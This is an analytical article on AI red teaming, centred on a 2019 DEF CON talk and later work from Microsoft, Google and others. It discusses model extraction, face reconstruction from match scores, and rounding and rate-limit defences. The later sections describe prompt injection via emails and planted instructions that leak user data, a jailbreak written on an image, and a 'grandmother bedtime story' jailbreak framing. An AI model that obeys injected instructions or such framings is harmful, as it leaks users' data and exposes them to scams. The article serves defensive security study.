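Two of these, not including differential privacy, develop Herbert-Voss's 2018 advice to give users as little information as possible and to combine the predictions of several models. According to the chapter list for the video of Herbert-Voss's talk, two other privacy techniques, partially homomorphic encryption and federated learning, came up in the questions at the end. *Attacking and Defending AI* (Hamiel, 2020), a slide deck from the same month, credits Herbert-Voss with much the same defences and adds a limit on retraining, but has no figures.

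The percentages are hard to interpret because Veracode gives no baselines. For the 75% figure, it doesn't give the original error rate, the number of people tested, or whether they were trying to fool the system. If each camera independently accepts a fraction q of strangers and both have to agree, together they accept q². Adding the second camera therefore reduces false acceptances by 1 − q, which is 99% if each camera wrongly accepts 1% of strangers. A 75% reduction would mean that each camera wrongly accepts 25% of strangers, which is far too many for a useful lock.

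The cameras more likely made the same mistakes. At an error rate of 1%, a 75% reduction means the second camera was also wrong in a quarter of the cases where the first was. This would explain why, according to Veracode, the reduction grew as the cameras moved further apart. A different kind of sensor might therefore help more than a second identical camera, although that is no guarantee either. *Red Bleed* (2025) demonstrates an attack with flat images on a commercial face login module that uses a near-infrared camera. A second check also rejects more legitimate users. If each camera independently rejects 2% of employees, the pair rejects almost 4%.

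The 60% figure could mean that the copied model was less accurate, that fewer attempts succeeded, or that the attacker needed more queries. The 85% figure could refer to attempted or successful attacks. Veracode does not say how many companies it covers, over what period, or whether similar companies without the defences also saw a decline. The three recommendations are sensible without these numbers, but a company could not use the numbers to decide how much to spend.

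### How much rounding helps

The advice to give coarser outputs can be checked with some arithmetic. Suppose the lock shows its match score, from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.0001. There are 10,001 possible scores, so one answer carries at most

log₂ 10,001 ≈ 13.3 bits

of information. In steps of 0.1 there are only 11 possible scores, and an answer carries at most log₂ 11 ≈ 3.5 bits. An attacker who needs a fixed amount of information and could have used every bit of the finer scores now needs at least 3.8 times as many queries.

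A lock that returns only "yes" or "no" reveals at most one bit per query, and usually much less. If it rejects 99% of an attacker's attempts, each result reveals only 0.08 bits on average, because the attacker could have predicted most of the rejections.

Rounding also hides small improvements. An attacker who wants to reconstruct an employee's face can alter a picture slightly, keep the change if the score rises, and repeat. If the score rises from 0.61 to 0.63 but the lock shows 0.6 both times, the attacker can't tell that the change helped. The BioAPI standard for biometric software claimed that returning scores in steps "eliminates this method of attack" (quoted in Adler, 2004).

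Rounding match scores doesn't stop an attacker from using them to reconstruct a face. In *Images Can Be Regenerated from Quantized Biometric Match Score Data* (2004), Adler kept the score close to a rounding step, so that small improvements became visible again. With almost no rounding, the reconstructed picture matched the target with 99.8% confidence. With the coarsest rounding, the confidence was still 97.8%, although the picture would not have fooled a system set to accept 1% of impostors. *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results* (2026) showed that attackers can reconstruct a face from "yes" and "no" answers alone, and the resulting images passed the system more than 98% of the time. This attack requires injecting many samples, so a red team should check whether the lock accepts data that did not come from its own camera.

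Attackers can also use such answers to copy models. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr and colleagues copied simple two-class models with an average of 41 queries when they could see detailed scores. When they could see only the predicted class, one method needed about 2,050 queries, and another needed 827 to make a copy that agreed with the original on over 99% of test inputs.

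Coarser outputs raise the attacker's costs, but the starting cost may be tiny. Amazon charged $0.0001 per prediction at the time, so 2,050 queries cost about 21 cents. If a service allows unlimited queries, hiding the scores of such a simple model would hardly deter anyone. A face recognition model is far larger and would take many more queries to copy, but the same reasoning applies.

Rounding is more useful with a limit on attempts. Adler's reconstruction took 135,000 comparisons, which an ordinary computer finished in about two hours. If the lock allowed only five attempts a minute, the same number would take almost 19 days. A permanent lockout after five failures would be stricter, but anyone could shut an employee out by failing on purpose.

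## Reception and influence on security practice

Little written reaction to the talk survives. The earliest came five days later, on 14 August 2019, when Rich Harang posted slides from the face recognition tutorial at the AI Village. In the post, *BSides/AI Village slide decks* (2019), Harang wrote that the tutorial covered only the "adversarial ML" side and recommended Herbert-Voss's talk on "attacking entire systems", joking, "I am, arguably, red-teaming like a chump". Harang also apologised for the clumsy code behind the tutorial's white-box attack, the kind of attack on the algorithm that Herbert-Voss criticises in the talk's abstract.

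Harang, a specialist, summed up the talk much as its abstract does, which is mild evidence that the talk matched the abstract. But he didn't say in the post whether he had watched the talk or agreed with it. In a one-sentence notice that November, the Berkman Klein Center said that Herbert-Voss "breaks down what it means to attack machine learning systems" but gave no opinion of the talk.

In slides from August 2020, Hamiel credits Herbert-Voss most clearly for that year's Black Hat talk. Hamiel, head of security research at Kudelski Security, sat on Black Hat's review board, so the newer talk was an obvious one to cite. The slides on attacks are fairly conventional and recommend three toolkits for attacking models. The system-level thinking appears in the advice on defence, where Hamiel tells companies to start with the basics and warns that technical remedies such as homomorphic encryption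 may make a model slower or less accurate.

### Security teams that reached the same view

Hyrum Anderson of Microsoft, who had experience attacking a company's own systems, made a similar case in February 2021. In *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, Anderson (2021) counted more than 2,300 papers on adversarial machine learning in six years. Yet in a red-team exercise at Microsoft, access control and permissions were the most important protection for systems that rely on machine learning. Anderson also says that almost 90% of organisations in a recent survey felt unequipped to protect their models. If this was the 2020 survey of 28 companies that Apruzzese and colleagues cite, that is about 25 companies.

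Red teams at Google and DeepMind presented their approach at DEF CON in 2023. In *AI red teaming tradecraft*, Brunner, Fabian and colleagues distinguish red teaming from "adversarial testing", which means trying individual attacks, such as prompting a model for toxic text. Their example of red teaming is acting as a crime group trying to get past abuse-detection software.

Their advice is more conditional than Herbert-Voss's. They say a conventional red team may be enough for a machine learning API. A company developing a model should test its infrastructure and supply chain as well as the model, and a product with a built-in model needs every kind of test. Two of the presenters could have brought this outlook from earlier jobs, since Daniel Fabian had been a penetration tester and Mikel Rodriguez had helped lead AI red teams for the US Department of Defense.

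### Microsoft's 100 products

The most detailed account of this kind of work comes from Microsoft. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) draw on more than 80 operations up to October 2024. They describe each attack by the system tested, the person the team is imitating, the techniques used, the weakness exploited, and the impact. When planning, the team first asks what real-world harm could follow, then works back to the ways someone could cause it.

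The team also considers what the model can do and where it will be used. Large models can often decode instructions written in an encoding such as base64, but a small model may not be able to, so testing it this way would waste time. The same model can also do far more damage when summarising patient records than when helping someone write stories.

Bullwinkel and colleagues' second lesson is "You don't have to compute gradients to break an AI system". Gradient methods need a lot of computing power, and they found that basic techniques often work as well or better. In one operation, the team wrote all its prompts by hand. It used prompts in a language with little training data to discover the names of a product's internal functions, then planted instructions in material that the model would read. These instructions made the model write a script calling those functions, and running the script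 leaked users' private data.

Another operation involved a video-processing product's outdated version of FFmpeg, a common program for handling video, and not the model. An attacker could upload a doctored playlist file that made the server send requests to addresses the attacker chose. Because those requests came from inside the network, they could reach resources that an outsider could not. The product team updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network.

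This resembles Herbert-Voss's argument, but the report supports it less fully than the lesson's title suggests. Of the five featured case studies, only the video product had a flaw outside the model. In another, a model that usually refused to help with illegal activities often complied when the team wrote the request on a picture. The other three concern a model's willingness to run a phone scam, its replies to people in distress, and gender stereotypes in generated images.

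Skipping gradients and attacking the whole system are separate pieces of advice, because writing a forbidden request on a picture needs no gradients but still targets only the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not compare the success rates of simple and gradient-based attacks, so their claim that simple ones often do as well rests on the team's judgement.

### The gap in 2025

Published research on AI red teaming was still largely separate from research on conventional red teaming six years after the talk. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) used an earlier review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on conventional ones. Every AI paper described an attack on an AI component, while none of the conventional papers did. None of the AI papers reported scanning for vulnerabilities or exploiting ordinary software flaws. This suggests that Herbert-Voss's advice had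 not become standard among people who publish on AI red teaming. Companies keep most of their tests private, so practice may be less divided than the literature.

Sinha and colleagues want the two groups to merge, arguing that AI systems must be tested "as *systems*, not as AI models", because attackers don't care whether a flaw belongs to the AI or the software. They also think conventional teams have something to learn. A programmer can often fix an ordinary bug with a small code change, but researchers have studied adversarial examples for over a decade without finding a reliable fix, so a red team that reports such a flaw has to suggest ways to manage it.

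In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) go further than Herbert-Voss by proposing that red teams follow a system through seven stages, from the first idea to its retirement, and begin by asking whether the problem needs AI at all. They come closest to the 2019 abstract in their section on data, where they complain that organisations often don't examine their data pipelines carefully enough until something goes wrong in production. They suggest questions for red teams to ask but do not test whether asking them finds more flaws.

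### Whether the talk influenced them

None of the main later papers cites the DEF CON talk:

| Paper | References | Cites the talk? | Work by Herbert-Voss that it cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apruzzese and colleagues | 197 | No | A paper on extracting training data from language models |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | 53 | No | A benchmark of hazardous knowledge in language models |
| Sinha and colleagues | 107 | No | The same paper on training data |
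| Majumdar and colleagues | 53 | No | None |

Academic papers often don't cite conference talks, so a missing citation is weak evidence on its own. But Apruzzese and colleagues were willing to cite informal sources, including Anderson's 2021 talk and a few tweets.

The citations lead back instead to Anderson, a co-author of Apruzzese and colleagues' 2022 paper, which Bullwinkel and colleagues and Sinha and colleagues both cite. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on software that detects network intrusions, also relies on it for the claim that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to avoid detection. The agreement among these papers is therefore less independent than it looks. If the 2022 paper missed sophisticated attacks, the later papers may repeat its mistake.

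Some of the ideas are also older than the talk. Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018 and had it look for ordinary security flaws as well as ways to fool models. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) recommended red-teaming AI. It asked how much the skills needed for red-teaming overlap with those needed to build AI, and whether there might be too many possible targets for a red team to find most of the serious flaws.

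Herbert-Voss may have had more influence through later work than through the talk. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) recommended that AI developers run red-team exercises and consider "the larger environment in which they are operating". Herbert-Voss, by then at OpenAI, was 51st of its 59 authors, who are listed roughly in order of contribution. The project also grew out of a workshop held in April 2019, four months before DEF CON. The paper shows that Herbert-Voss was among people who thought along these lines, but not that the talk persuaded any of them.

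On the available evidence, the talk looks like an early statement of a view that several security teams reached through their own work. Audience members may well have changed how they worked without writing about it.

### How "red teaming" came to include harmful outputs

In 2018, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* still used "red team" in the security sense. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues wanted red teams to look for accidental failures as well as deliberate misuse. They mostly discussed bias in a separate section, where they proposed paying outsiders to report it.

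The meaning of "red-teaming" widened further after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A chatbot can write something harmful without anyone breaking into a system, and developers needed people to provoke such failures before the public did. One way was to phrase a forbidden request in kind language. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* gives the example of someone who asks for bomb-making instructions as a bedtime story like the ones their grandmother used to tell. More than 2,500 hackers red-teamed AI systems at DEF CON in 2023, according to Siva Kumar's *A Few Useful Lessons about AI Red Teaming* (2023).

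Microsoft's team changed in the same direction. It concentrated on application security in 2021 and later spent more time on harmful content. The team no longer has to imitate an attacker and can instead imitate an ordinary user who gets a harmful answer by accident. Bullwinkel and colleagues think this is probably worse than giving the same answer to someone who worked to get it.

Sven Cattell, who organised the 2023 exercise at DEF CON, objects to the wider use of the term "red teaming". In the abstract of a 2024 talk, listed by the newsletter tl;dr sec, Cattell argues that testing for bias, or making it harder for a chatbot to say bad things, is not really red teaming because there is no adversary. Cattell admits to having abused the term too and calls the 2023 event "misnamed". Cattell also complains that many newcomers don't know the history of machine learning security, tracing it to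 a vulnerability documented in 2004.

Cattell's distinction works well for bias tests and for conversations with distressed users. It works less well for a scammer who tricks a model into helping with fraud, because the scammer is an adversary even though the result is only harmful text. Majumdar and colleagues have nearly the opposite complaint, that security teams had already narrowed the term by treating red teaming as purely adversarial, when its military version also meant questioning a plan's assumptions.

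Companies increasingly call all of this AI red teaming. Microsoft's Black Hat course for security professionals, *AI Red Teaming in Practice*, covers ordinary software flaws, flaws specific to AI, and harmful outputs. Combining them is useful as long as the people who commission a test know which parts it includes. Otherwise, a company that pays for a week of hostile prompts may believe it has red-teamed its product when nobody has checked who can change the product's data.

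### Language models and agents

Herbert-Voss spoke about face detection and self-driving cars, and the argument does not automatically apply to language models. It does fit one recent attack well. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe how Weiss and colleagues reconstructed encrypted replies from chatbots, including Microsoft's Copilot. The services sent each reply in small pieces, and the size of the encrypted pieces revealed the length of the words or word fragments inside. Training the model would not have fixed this, because the flaw was in how the services transmitted the text.

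The strongest reason for doubt is that a language model takes instructions from text, so the model can be the easiest part of a system to attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of an assistant that summarises a user's emails. A scammer sends an email with hidden instructions, which the assistant follows, showing the user a malicious link. The scammer doesn't need a password, gradients or access to the company's servers. This attack, called prompt injection, works because models have difficulty distinguishing their owner's instructions from the data they are supposed to process.

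Prompt injection makes it harder to separate attacks on the algorithm from attacks on the system. A malicious email arrives through the data pipeline, where Herbert-Voss told red teams to look, but it does harm only because of a weakness in the model. Brunner and colleagues treat this as a change in who the attacker is. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot attacks it directly, whereas in prompt injection a third party uses the model to attack its user.

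Attackers also have better access to models than they did in 2019. Anyone can download an open-weight model, compute its gradients and try the resulting attack on other models. Brunner and colleagues list such transferable attacks as a growing problem. But Bullwinkel and colleagues observe that handwritten jailbreaks circulate much more widely on forums than the strings of odd characters that gradient methods produce.

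Better defences in the model help, but probably not enough. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, found that attacks adapted to a particular defence beat most of the published defences it tested. Even a good defence can fail against a patient attacker. Suppose that each malicious email has a 1% chance of fooling the assistant and that the attempts are independent. An attacker who sends 300 emails then succeeds at least once with a probability of

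1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

If the company halves the risk to 0.5% per email, the attacker needs about 600 emails for the same chance of success. Real attempts are not independent, since identical emails tend to fail in the same way, and somebody may notice hundreds of them. But sending email costs almost nothing, so having to send twice as many is a small obstacle.

Limiting what the assistant can do, by contrast, can prevent harm even when an injection succeeds. If the software around the model blocks it from sending data to unknown addresses, an attacker can't leak the inbox that way, however many emails they send. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise developers to assume that a language model given untrusted input may produce any output and may reveal any private information in that input. A red team can apply the same assumption by starting with control of the model's output and testing what the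 rest of the system allows.
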